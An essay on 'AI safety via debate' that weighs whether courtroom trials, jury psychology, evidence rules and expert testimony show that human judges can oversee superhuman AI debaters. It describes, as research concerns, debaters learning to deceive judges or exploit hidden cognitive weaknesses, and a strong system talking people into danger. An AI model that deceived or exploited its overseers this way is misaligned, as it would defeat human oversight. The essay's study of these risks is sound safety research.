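# Human Courts, Superhuman Debaters: Does Shared Cognition Keep Persuasion Honest?

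## The debate proposal and the comparison with courts

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems to answer honestly when people cannot check the answers. Two AI systems argue before a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, who decides which of them won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at the AI company OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). People often explain it by comparison with a trial, where jurors settle technical questions they could not have investigated alone after hearing two sides argue. But everyone in a courtroom has a human mind, while the method is intended for debaters far more capable than the judge. It is an open question how much trials can tell us about that case.

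### Training systems whose work people cannot check

Developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score or rank a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards whatever scores well. This works only as long as those people can tell good work from bad. Where they can't, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues expect RLHF to produce models that merely sound truthful (*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, 2023). In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, who ran debate experiments at OpenAI in 2019, compare the situation to hiring a physicist and paying her according to how good her answers look to a layperson. The layperson will get lazy and incorrect answers. A system with superhuman knowledge of physics would face the same incentive.

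Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight. Irving and colleagues order tasks by how hard they are for people to oversee. People can demonstrate the easiest tasks. They cannot perform some harder ones, such as a simulated robot's backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. With harder tasks still, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism may also be flawed, so something has to criticise that criticism, and continuing this process leads to debate.

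### The rules of the game

In the simplest version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the whole exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's win is the other's loss. The debaters learn by self-play, in which a model competes against itself, the way the program AlphaZero learned Go and chess. After training, the system can give its answer without holding the debate.

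The paper's running example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which puts her ahead. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. At each step the judge might have wrongly thought the matter settled, so the exchange ends only when one debater sees nothing further that would change the judge's mind.

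This exchange leaves out most of what one could say about Alaska and Bali. The possible points and counterpoints form a tree with far too many branches to show anyone, and a debate follows a single path through it. Irving and colleagues argue that one path is still good evidence about the whole tree if two strong opponents chose it. They compare this to Go, where a novice who cannot evaluate two professionals' moves can still count the score at the end and conclude that the winner probably played better.

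They make the idea precise with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program H that must finish in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

- With no help, H can answer a question q only if H(q) settles it. These questions form the class P.
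- If one system may offer evidence x, H can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) holds". This is the class NP.
- If an opponent may reply with y, the form becomes "there is an x such that for every y, H(q, x, y) holds", which reaches further again.
- If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the question, the game reaches PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

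Counting prime numbers shows how such a weak judge can settle a hard question. Alice claims to know how many primes lie below some huge number, and she also gives the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob picks the part where her count is wrong, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime. A range of a billion numbers takes about thirty halvings.

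Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and list what the theory leaves out. It assumes a judge who has limited computing power but never makes a mistake, and debaters who have unlimited computing power. The assumption of an error-free judge matters most for the comparison with courts, because the theorem doesn't cover a judge whom a debater can trick into a wrong verdict.

For real judges, the proposal therefore rests on an explicit assumption that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, the hope is that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium (a state in which neither debater could do better by changing strategy alone). The proposal treats whether the assumption holds in a given setting as an empirical question.

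### Early tests, and the single adviser as a yardstick

Their first test used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture. Two debaters saw the whole picture, and each committed in advance to a digit, the honest one to the right digit and the liar to a wrong one. They then took turns choosing pixels to reveal, and they could not fake them. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time, or 74.4% if the liar did not have to commit to a digit beforehand.

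The successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, whereas the classifier's errors on random pixels had no obvious pattern. Irving and colleagues suspect the cause was the rule that debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels, because an honest debater could not prove that a digit wasn't an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink. So even in this toy experiment, debaters who searched for a win found where the judge and rules together were weakest, though the honest debater still won about eight games in nine.

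Michael and colleagues tested whether an opponent helps people judge arguments in ordinary language. They compared debate with a format they introduced called consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single adviser who has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer to defend. The questions were about science fiction stories that only the debaters and advisers had read. Most of the participants came from New York University's debate team. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and advisers defending a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. When GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, argued in place of people, the researchers found no significant difference between the two formats. They attributed this partly to how badly GPT-4 argued for wrong answers.

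This is decent evidence that a human opponent keeps a human persuader in check. But it covers only one sort of advantage, because the debaters had a text that the judge lacked and were otherwise the judge's equals. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) lists mathematical and logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge among the ways superhuman systems will probably differ from people. Michael and colleagues also concede that there may be strong dishonest strategies that their human debaters couldn't work out. If so, their judges did well partly because the dishonest debaters weren't skilled enough.

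### What the proposal's authors feared about judges

Many of the worries Irving and colleagues raise about debate concern the human judge. People have a belief bias, meaning they rate an argument by whether it fits what they already think, regardless of its logic. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob may be unable to correct it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), where the experimenters took account of judges' beliefs before the debate, judges who started out less confident benefited more from it. This result is consistent with the worry but doesn't prove it, because confident judges may have had less to correct.

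The judge might also fail to understand the dispute. In a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, the debaters might narrow their disagreement to one small inference, and the judge might still not know what its terms mean. Irving and colleagues can accept debaters that honestly admit ignorance when a question is too hard to settle, but they warn that "successful lies could be disastrous". They also consider whether a strong, ill-intentioned system could talk a person into doing something dangerous. They doubt that one short sentence would be enough, and they expect the opponent to win by exposing the attempt. This defense requires well-matched debaters, since a debater who is too strong may lie in ways that the other cannot refute. Using the same model on both sides makes them well matched. Still, they admit that training a superhuman system to be as convincing as possible sounds a lot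 like training it to deceive.

A year later, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell described debate as an amplifier. With a good enough judge, debate would remove the judge's biases and improve the judge's reasoning. But it would magnify a poor judge's faults, and the best debater might win with convincing but wrong arguments that rely on those faults. They guessed that a threshold of ability separates the two outcomes, and said that nobody knew whether people are above it.

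The worry recurs in more recent work. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to prove to rely on debate. They wrote it at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with Irving as a co-author. They are concerned about systematic mistakes by judges rather than random ones, which should average out over many rounds of training. Developers could run trial debates and look for known biases, they write, but "there might still be biases we are unaware of". They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case. They limit their sketch to a system that is not extremely superhuman and to questions about AI research, where they expect people to have less systematic bias.

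### The trial as a precedent

In an adversarial trial, each party has an advocate who presents its case as strongly as the rules allow. Each advocate may call witnesses, and the opposing advocate may cross-examine them with pointed questions meant to expose gaps, mistakes and lies. The judge decides questions of law. The fact-finder, usually a jury and sometimes the judge, decides what happened, for instance whether the defendant shot the victim and meant to. As *Parallels between AI safety by debate and evidence law* points out, this makes the trial one of the few human debates that combine high stakes with a serious aim of finding the truth.

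Courts resemble the debate game in that someone without expertise has to choose between two skilled opponents who both want to win. BlueDot Impact's *Can we make AI systems safer by having them debate each other?* explains the idea through jurors, whom we trust to reach a verdict though they are experts in neither law nor forensics. OpenAI's announcement of the proposal, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), likens the debaters to expert witnesses trying to convince a jury. Irving and colleagues call debates between humans "a useful analogy" and single out legal argument, but caution that an advocate has to defend the client's side, whereas their debaters choose what to argue and may both defend the same answer. They also want to know more about when legal argument reaches the truth and when it fails. Courts also rely on rules of evidence and penalties for lying, but the objection to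 using them as a precedent concerns cognition.

### The objection in four premises

In court, the advocate, the opponent, the fact-finder and the people who wrote the rules all have the same kinds of perception, memory, reasoning and bias. This is what "shared cognition" means here. A debate between superhuman systems would lack it, which is the basis of the objection.

1. Courts work partly because advocates can use only persuasion that other humans recognise.
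2. Human judgment has weaknesses that no human advocate knows about but that a much more capable debater could find.
3. Training debaters to win would lead them to those weaknesses.
4. An equally capable opponent would not reliably cancel the effect.

Therefore the record of courts says little about debate between superhuman systems.

The objection depends on exploits that can move a verdict regardless of the truth and that no human recognises as tricks. These differ from textbook biases such as anchoring, the pull of the first number one hears, which an opponent can name and a judge can learn to discount. An opposing debater might easily spot an unfamiliar exploit, but it would then have to explain the trick to a judge who feels only that the other side made a good point.

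The literature on debate supports some of these premises better than others. The idea that courts owe part of their success to recognisable persuasion is a conjecture, one possible answer to the question Irving and colleagues raised about when legal argument works. Buhl and colleagues grant that people may have biases nobody has noticed, which is a weaker claim than that a debater could find and use them. Irving and Askell come close to the claim about training, since they expect the best-playing debater to take advantage of a weak judge. The claim about the opponent contradicts the central assumption of the 2018 proposal. The best support for this claim so far is the problem of obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can locate.

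Irving and Askell also come closest to the conclusion. They wanted researchers to study debate with people in every role, but warned that such experiments would never perfectly match debates between AI systems. Still, they thought a finding that one format works better than another might carry over to machines, even if the accuracy of human debates doesn't. Similarly, the record of trials may be a fair guide to which procedures help, while being a poor guide to how often superhuman debate would reach the truth.

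The conclusion also leaves open the possibility that debate works well even if the first three premises are true of it. The fourth could be false, and exploits hardly matter if opponents cancel them. Proving that opponents do so would require experiments with capable AI debaters, because no court trial has ever included one.

The objection's force depends on the capability gap, meaning how far the debaters' abilities exceed the judge's. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of oversight methods across four games. Debate did best at any given gap in playing strength, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. Such a decline would be likely with or without unfamiliar exploits, since a stronger system can also win by arguing better in ways everyone recognises.

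## Why shared human limits might keep courtroom persuasion in check

The objection assumes that courts work partly because advocates can persuade only in ways that other humans recognise. Shared cognition could create this limit in three ways, each of which needs different evidence.

The simplest reason is that lawyers have the same limits on attention and reasoning as jurors, so they can't build an argument too intricate for any person to follow. But their arguments can still be quite intricate, since a lawyer may work for months on a case that the jurors hear once.

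Shared cognition also lets people foresee each other's tricks. An advocate who seats the victim's weeping mother in the front row expects it to work because it would work on her. Her opponent can foresee the tactic for the same reason and object in advance, and the people who wrote the rules could foresee it too. None of them needs a psychological theory to do this, because they can all tell how the tactic would affect them.

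Finally, listeners may have defences of their own. People have presumably been deceiving each other for as long as they have been talking, and the ability to resist deception may have developed alongside the ability to deceive. Jurors would then arrive in court with defences against human liars that don't depend on the lawyers or the rules.

A superhuman debater is by definition not bound by the human limit on complexity. Whether it would also get past human foresight and listeners' defences depends on how those work.

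### Listeners' defences

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) propose that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from other people. Their argument is evolutionary. Listeners make the effort to understand speakers in the hope of learning something true and relevant, but speakers want to produce some effect on listeners and do best by saying whatever will produce it, true or false. Listeners who believed everything could lose more than they gained. Yet people communicate all the time, which suggests that they adjust their trust well enough for both sides to benefit on average. Sperber and colleagues conclude that vigilance and communication must have evolved together. They compare vigilance to walking down a crowded street, where we trust strangers not to bump into us but also keep track of where they are going, mostly without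 noticing that we do.

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued that people automatically accept what they hear and only afterwards, if at all, reject it. His team showed people sentences about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. People who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false sentences as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that nobody had any reason to care what a Monishna was. They cite a similar experiment by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov, in which the automatic acceptance disappeared. It used sentences like "Patrick is a good father", where learning that the sentence is false tells you something about Patrick. Trial testimony is much more like the sentence about Patrick, so Gilbert's result is weak evidence that jurors are gullible.

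A more serious difficulty is that people are bad at spotting lies. Bond and DePaulo pooled about two hundred studies in 2006 and found that people correctly distinguished lies from truths 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The philosopher Kourken Michaelian uses findings like this to argue that testimony is reliable mainly because speakers are usually honest, and that listeners' vigilance adds little. If he's right, perjury laws and witnesses' reputations do more to keep testimony honest than jurors' ability to detect lies. Defenders of vigilance can answer that these studies mostly test whether people can detect lies from a speaker's manner. Outside the laboratory, listeners also consider whether a story is plausible and what the speaker stands to gain.

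Mercier and Sperber extended the idea to reasoning in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011). Their argumentative theory holds that reasoning evolved mainly to produce arguments that persuade others and to evaluate the arguments others make. They claim that we are biased and lazy when we argue for our own side but much more demanding when someone else tries to convince us. One of their best pieces of evidence is the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle that only about one person in ten solves alone. Groups that discuss it do far better, because someone who has the right answer can usually convince the rest.

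Such minds seem well suited to an adversarial trial, in which two partisans produce arguments and somebody else evaluates them. Jonathan Evans, a psychologist of reasoning, objected that people also reason to plan and to imagine possibilities. He may be right, but courts depend on how well people evaluate arguments, whatever reasoning evolved for. A bigger problem is that anyone can verify the answer to the Wason task once someone has explained it, whereas jurors can't verify who stabbed the victim that way, and they can't interrupt the lawyers to argue back.

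In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Mercier argues that propaganda, advertising and demagogues mostly fail to change people's minds. He rejects the idea of an arms race in which liars keep finding ways past listeners' defences. In his view, humans began as stubborn listeners, and their more sophisticated mechanisms exist largely to let them accept more. Someone whose sophisticated mechanisms stop working should therefore revert to disbelief. This is one of the better reasons to doubt that a superhuman debater could overwhelm a judge, since an overloaded judge might refuse to be persuaded. But Mercier also thinks that good arguments change minds, and a debater trained to win would try to produce arguments that seem good.

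His critics can point to beliefs that spread despite vigilance. Cognition and Culture's *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness* describes a community that doesn't welcome dissenters and whose members seem to have given up their usual caution. The essay offers ordinary psychological explanations, including biased heuristics and inattention. Trials at least guarantee that a dissenter gets to speak. But none of this research involved speakers much more capable than their listeners. If vigilance evolved to suit human speakers, it would be least dependable against speakers like that.

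### Evidence rules as a catalogue of familiar biases

The Federal Rules of Evidence, which apply in US federal courts, are partly a written record of what lawyers and trial judges expect to mislead jurors.

Rule 403 is the most general. As quoted in Justia's *Rule 403*, it says a trial judge may exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice or misleading the jury "substantially" outweigh its probative value (how much it helps prove something). The drafters' note, reprinted in Crushendo's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, puts "inducing decision on a purely emotional basis" at the worst end of these risks.

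Rule 404 generally bars a prosecutor from proving that a man started a particular fight by showing that he is a violent person. The drafters' note in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Rule 404* (2015) quotes a California law commission's warning that character evidence proves little, distracts people from what happened, and tempts them to reward good people and punish bad ones, whatever the other evidence shows.

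The rule against hearsay concerns people the opponent can't question. The University of Iowa's *Article VIII. Hearsay (Rules 801-807)* defines hearsay as a statement made outside the current trial or hearing that a party offers to prove what the statement asserts. If a police officer testifies that a neighbour told him she saw the defendant running away, the jury can't watch anyone cross-examine the neighbour. The rule rests on a theory of how human witnesses go wrong. The drafters' introduction, in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013), lists perception, memory and narration as the things to consider in evaluating a witness, and some writers add sincerity.

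When evidence is legitimate for one purpose but misleading for another, the trial judge can admit it with a limiting instruction, which tells jurors to use it only for the legitimate purpose. Suppose a witness testifies that a car was blue but had earlier told a friend that it was red. Under the federal rule in force in October 2026, jurors can usually treat the earlier statement as a reason to doubt the witness, but not as proof that the car was red. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025), which proposes changes to the federal rules, called such instructions "confusing" and recommended letting jurors use the statement for both purposes, partly because the witness can be cross-examined. The Supreme Court of the United States (2026) adopted the change, effective December 1, 2026.

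Lawyers compiled this catalogue largely from experience, and they disagree about its contents. Goode (2024), in *The Case for Abolishing the Civil Character-Evidence Rule*, wants to remove one of its best-known entries from civil cases. *A New Baseline for Character Evidence* (2023) argues that the character rules work best for a defendant who resembles a middle-class white man with no criminal record, since he looks respectable and the rules keep out evidence that he isn't. Other defendants may set off jurors' prejudices just by sitting in the courtroom. Everyone involved knows about that bias, but the defendant's lawyer has no item of evidence to object to.

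The catalogue also assumes human witnesses. While drafting a possible rule on AI-generated evidence, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) noted that the hearsay rule probably wouldn't apply, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, one of the courts' main safeguards, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. The draft would ordinarily require a human expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. In May 2026 the committee put off a decision so that specialists could examine the draft, and it described rule-making as slow compared with the technology.

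### A gruesome photograph

Suppose a man is on trial for murder. He accepts that the victim was stabbed to death but says someone else did it. The prosecutor wants to show the jury enlarged colour photographs of the body.

In a 2006 experiment, Bright and Goodman-Delahunty gave mock jurors a written summary of a murder trial with gruesome photographs, neutral photographs or none. The jurors who saw gruesome photographs were angrier with the defendant than those who saw none, and gave the prosecution's evidence more weight. Their anger partly explained the extra weight, although a picture of a wound doesn't show who caused it.

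The defence lawyer can tell without reading the study that the photographs will make jurors want to punish somebody, and the defendant is the only person they can punish. She objects under Rule 403, out of the jury's hearing. She argues that the photographs prove almost nothing that matters because nobody disputes how the victim died, and that a pathologist could describe the wounds with a diagram.

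The trial judge then weighs the photographs' danger against their value. The drafters' note in Justia's *2013 US Code* (2013) advises judges to consider whether a limiting instruction is likely to work and whether the party has other means of proof. Both considerations favour the defence here. But the danger must *substantially* outweigh the value before the judge can exclude the photographs, so the test leans towards admission. The judge might allow one small photograph, exclude the enlargements and tell jurors to use it only to understand the pathologist's testimony. If the angle of the wounds could show whether the killer was left-handed, the photographs would be much more valuable as evidence, and the judge might admit them all.

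This is how the premise is supposed to work. The prosecutor, the defence lawyer and the trial judge all understand the effect of the photographs because they are susceptible to it themselves. The drawback is that the judge has to look at the photographs to rule on them.

One result of the experiment does not fit the premise well. Conviction rates were higher with photographs than without them, even when the photographs were neutral. A lawyer who objects only to gory photographs would miss this effect. Pictures of any kind may make a case feel more solid. The effect looks like a small influence on verdicts that advocates could have been using for years without anyone recognising it as a trick.

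### What judge-jury agreement can show

Comparing jury verdicts with an experienced observer's might reveal whether human persuasion often pushes juries away from the truth. For *The American Jury* (1966), Kalven and Zeisel asked trial judges across the United States how they would have decided cases that juries were deciding. Judge and jury agreed in 78% of the 3,576 criminal trials in their data.

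Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues (2005), in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, repeated the exercise with about 300 trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. Trial judges gave their own verdicts before they heard the jury's. The rate of agreement was 75%, although it ranged from 64% in Washington to 89% in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix. (Both overall figures split hung juries evenly between conviction and acquittal.)

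When the judge and jury disagreed, the jury was usually more lenient. In 19% of all trials, the jury acquitted a defendant whom the judge would have convicted, while the reverse happened in 6%. Complicated evidence and law explained little of this. Eisenberg and colleagues think it happens mainly because juries require stronger proof to convict. Kalven and Zeisel had also suggested that close cases free jurors to act on values outside the law, as Farrell and Givelber (2010) recount in *Liberation Reconsidered*.

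Verdicts also followed the strength of the evidence to some extent. Juries convicted in 98 of the 113 cases where the trial judge thought the prosecution's evidence strong, which is reassuring, but they also convicted in 12 of the 26 where the judge thought it weak, which is much less so.

The Supreme Court relied on this kind of research when it upheld the right to a jury in *Duncan v. Louisiana* (1968). *Liberation Reconsidered* notes that the Court cited Kalven and Zeisel for the conclusion that juries understand the evidence and decide soundly. However, agreement between judges and juries is much weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks.

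Judges and juries would often agree by chance, because most defendants who go to trial are convicted. *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (Spencer, 2006) leaves out hung juries and finds that judges and juries agreed in 80% of cases in the older data and 77% in the newer. In the older data, judges favoured conviction in 83.5% of cases and juries in 67.9%. If each had given verdicts at random at those rates, they would still have agreed in about 62% of cases (0.835 × 0.679 + 0.165 × 0.321).

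Spencer then works out what agreement could tell us about accuracy. Suppose that judge and jury are each right with probability *p* and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate *A* is

*A* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

and therefore

*p* = ½(1 ± √(2*A* − 1)).

With *A* at 77%, this gives a *p* of either 87% or 13%, because a pair who are usually wrong would agree as often as a pair who are usually right. Spencer sensibly takes the higher figure, but the reason for choosing it has to come from outside the data.

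The assumption of independence matters even more here. Judge and jury watch the same lawyers and witnesses, and they may share the same biases. If this makes them agree 14 percentage points more often than independent deciders would, the jury's estimated accuracy falls from 87% to 76%. Spencer therefore thinks 87% is probably too high, and warns against applying it beyond the cases in the study.

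These studies can't test the premise directly, because a trick that fooled both the trial judge and the jury would make them agree more. Comparing two human deciders can reveal differences between them, such as how much proof each requires, but not errors they share.

### Biases that survive being named

Experimenters can find errors of that kind by changing one irrelevant detail and seeing whether decisions change. They have done this many times with biases that are now well known.

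Anchoring is the clearest case. In 1996, Chapman and Bornstein gave mock jurors an injury claim and varied only the amount the claimant requested. A request for $100 produced an average award of about $1,000, while a request for $1 billion produced about $490,000.

Trial judges are also swayed by irrelevant numbers. For *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich asked 167 federal magistrate judges to decide an award for a badly injured plaintiff in a written case. Half first ruled on a meritless motion based on the claim that the case was worth less than the $75,000 needed to bring it in federal court. The motion cut the average award by 29%, from $1,249,000 to $882,000. In a German study published in 2006, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack had judges and prosecutors roll loaded dice before sentencing a shoplifter in a fictional case. Those who rolled a three gave about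 five months on average, and those who rolled a nine gave nearly eight, even though the dice were obviously not evidence.

The American judges were less prone to framing, the tendency to choose differently when the same options appear as gains or as losses. About 40% favoured a settlement when they saw it from the plaintiff's side, as a gain, and 25% favoured an equivalent settlement when they saw it from the defendant's side, as a loss. Laypeople usually show a bigger difference.

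Hindsight is harder to avoid in court because a trial nearly always begins after something has gone wrong. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked some people whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood. Three-quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. Others were told that the city had taken no precautions and a flood had followed, and most of them judged the city negligent. An instruction warning them about hindsight made no significant difference.

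That failure casts doubt on jury instructions in general. In 2006, Steblay and colleagues pooled 48 studies of jurors who heard inadmissible evidence and were then told to ignore it. The evidence still shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, though jurors complied better when the judge gave a reason for the ruling.

Legal training doesn't reliably enable people to ignore information they know they shouldn't use. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski reported in 2005 that trial judges had trouble disregarding several kinds of such information, including settlement demands and privileged conversations between lawyer and client. But the judges did manage to ignore a confession that the police had obtained improperly, and to decide whether a search was justified without being swayed by what it had turned up.

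Most of these experiments used short written cases with nothing at stake, and mock jurors often decided alone. Real trials give people more time and much more evidence, so the effects may be smaller there. But rule-makers have found similar trouble in actual cases. When a defendant testifies, US law sometimes lets the prosecution reveal earlier convictions to cast doubt on his honesty. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules found that many courts had misapplied the test for this evidence and admitted convictions that resembled the crime charged or were otherwise inflammatory. They did so even though the catalogue included a warning to trial judges about this danger. Appeals rarely correct these errors, because a defendant who stays silent to keep his record from the jury loses the right to appeal the ruling.

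### Whether the premise survives

Recognising a persuasive trick doesn't always allow courts to neutralise it, so a strong version of the premise fails. Anchoring has been known for half a century, yet it still sways trial judges. The neutral photographs also suggest that advocates can influence jurors in ways that neither side has noticed. Human persuasion in court is recognisable only in the sense that people could identify its effects if they studied them carefully.

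The original premise is weaker, claiming only that courts work *partly* because people can recognise persuasion. That remains plausible. A defence lawyer who recognises a tactic can object before the jury sees the photographs, so jurors don't have to try to forget them. Recognition also lets both advocates use the same tricks. If the plaintiff's lawyer asks for ten million dollars, the defence can suggest fifty thousand. But nobody has measured how much this contributes to courts' accuracy. There are no trials with unrecognisable persuasion for comparison, and physical evidence or the penalties for lying may matter more.

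Courts evidently function even though familiar biases do damage and fact-finders have exploitable weaknesses, so perhaps debate could too. This reply to the objection works only to the extent that courts cope for reasons that would also apply to debate. Anchoring, for example, shifts an award only so far, and either side can use it. An unfamiliar exploit might not be so limited, and it might help a dishonest debater more than an honest one.

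## Expert witnesses, who know what jurors cannot check

A gruesome photograph affects the defence lawyer much as it affects the jurors, so she knows what to object to. But when a toxicologist testifies that an industrial chemical gave a man cancer, the jurors, lawyers and trial judge can't tell from their own reactions whether the testimony is right. The toxicologist knows far more about the subject than anyone deciding the case, which makes expert testimony the nearest thing in court to a capability gap.

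Lawyers have long complained about expert testimony. Haack's *Trials & tribulations* (2003) quotes the US Supreme Court's 1858 remark that one could obtain opposite opinions from supposed experts "in any amount". Cheng, Currier and Hampton's *Embracing Deference* (2023) cites Judge Learned Hand on the underlying problem: courts call experts because jurors can't answer a technical question themselves, but ask the jurors to answer it when the experts disagree.

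### Brewer's argument

In *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process* (1998), the legal philosopher Scott Brewer turned this difficulty into a sceptical argument about trials. He imagines that mathematicians disagree about whether Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem. To settle it, we gather a dozen people who aren't mathematicians, let both camps address them, and accept whatever they decide. Few of us would trust the result, but Brewer thinks courts do something disturbingly similar.

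He then considers how a non-expert could choose between two scientists who disagree. Dillon (2018), in *Expertise on Trial*, sets out the options.

- **Judge the science directly.** Non-experts can't do this, because they don't understand it well enough.
- **Check the reasoning.** A juror might catch an expert contradicting himself, but few failures of reasoning are that obvious. Mistakes in statistics rarely are.
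- **Watch the expert's manner.** We have no reason to think that a confident, likeable scientist is more often right.
- **Compare credentials.** The juror has to know which credentials matter, and can only learn that from other experts, whose authority also needs checking. This is a regress. And even a juror who knows which credentials matter will often find that the two experts have equally good ones, which Brewer calls underdetermination.

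Dillon considers underdetermination the more serious problem, because in practice people stop the regress by trusting well-known universities and journals. Brewer concludes that when the experts are sincere and about equally qualified, a non-expert does no better on average than a coin toss.

Brewer ends by applying his argument about knowledge to law. If a court tossed a coin to decide whether a traffic light had been red, we would reject the verdict even if the coin happened to give the right answer. He thinks a verdict that rests on an arbitrary choice between experts is unjustified for the same reason. He says it violates a principle he calls "intellectual due process".

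Brewer's argument is hard to rebut if jurors can't follow any of the science. But experts' disagreements sometimes come down to a simple question, such as whether a study that exposed people to a chemical had a control group. AI debate relies on this possibility, as when the dispute over counting primes comes down to a single number. Brewer's argument applies fully only to disputes that the two sides can't narrow in this way. How much narrowing a dispute would help jurors depends partly on whether they can recognise a simple flaw in a study.

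### Credentials and difficult language

Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, tested whether people fall back on credentials when they can't follow the science. They showed 54 mock jurors a one-hour video of a trial in which a worker blamed his cancer on PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals. The company admitted he had been exposed to them, so the case depended on two scientists, one for each side.

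The defence's scientist always had impressive credentials and used difficult language. The experimenters varied the credentials and language of the worker's scientist. In some versions he had degrees from prestigious universities and 45 published articles on cancer, while in others he had studied at obscure places and published much less. He either spoke plainly about liver disease in rats and monkeys or used terms like "hepatomegaly" and "lymphoid atrophy". Four graduate students in molecular biology judged that the plain and difficult versions contained equivalent information.

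When the testimony was difficult, 91% of jurors sided with the worker if his scientist had the better credentials, compared with 64% if his scientist had the weaker ones. When the testimony was plain, 64% sided with the worker if his scientist had the better credentials and 83% if his scientist had the weaker ones, but this difference was not statistically significant.

The verdicts are weaker evidence than the reported p-value suggests. Cooper and colleagues report a p-value of 0.001 for the gap between 91% and 64%, which would mean that chance alone rarely produces a gap that large. But those percentages correspond to 11 of 12 jurors and 10 of 16, for which the same test gives about 0.18. The jurors' estimates of the likelihood that PCBs had caused the cancer differed more clearly. After difficult testimony, they averaged 96% with the better-credentialed scientist and 49% with the other.

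Even when the worker's scientist had the better set of credentials, they only matched his opponent's, so credentials can't fully explain why nearly every juror in that group favored the worker's side. It also isn't foolish for jurors to consider credentials, since courts instruct them to, as Dillon notes. Cross-examination or deliberation might have directed the jurors' attention to the science, but this experiment included neither.

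### Flaws that judges, lawyers and jurors miss

The psychologist Margaret Kovera has spent about thirty years studying whether people in court can recognise bad science. She describes the work in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*. In an experiment she published with Bradley McAuliff in 2000, trial judges read about a psychologist's proposed testimony in a workplace harassment case. The testimony was about the psychologist's own study of whether sexually suggestive material changes how men behave towards women at work.

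Some of the judges read about a sound study, and others read about one with a basic flaw. One flawed version had no control group of men who hadn't seen the material. Another had a confound, a second difference between the groups that could explain the result. In a third, the experimenter's expectations might have influenced how the men behaved. None of these flaws affected whether the judges would admit the testimony.

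Lawyers did no better with the same materials. They questioned the design of the sound study as often as the designs of the flawed ones, and 95% said they would ask the court to exclude the testimony, whatever the study's quality. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* explains that most lawyers would routinely ask to exclude any expert who hurt their case. A trial judge therefore learns almost nothing from the request. A judge would learn as little from a debater who challenged every statement its opponent made.

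Kovera reports that jurors in several later experiments also overlooked confounds, missing control groups and experimenters' expectations. But Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, cite a study in which the quality of an expert's science influenced jurors who enjoy thinking hard, but not the rest.

Jurors can also learn a good deal of science during a trial. In *Science in the Jury Box*, mock jurors heard an expert explain mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit from their mothers. They understood the biology moderately well, and better after they deliberated, though some still made mistakes about what the DNA meant for the case. Understanding what an expert explains is easier than noticing what he leaves out, and jurors need an opponent mainly to point out the omissions.

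### Whether an opponent makes jurors more discerning

An opponent is useful if jurors come to trust good science more than bad. If jurors only become more suspicious of everyone, the honest expert loses as much credibility as the dishonest one.

Cross-examination sometimes helps jurors notice flawed science. In Kovera's experiments, a lawyer who understood the science could get jurors to see the problem with a missing control group. This failed when the flaw was a measure that didn't capture what it was supposed to, or a psychological test that gave inconsistent results. Jurors may find a missing control group easier to understand.

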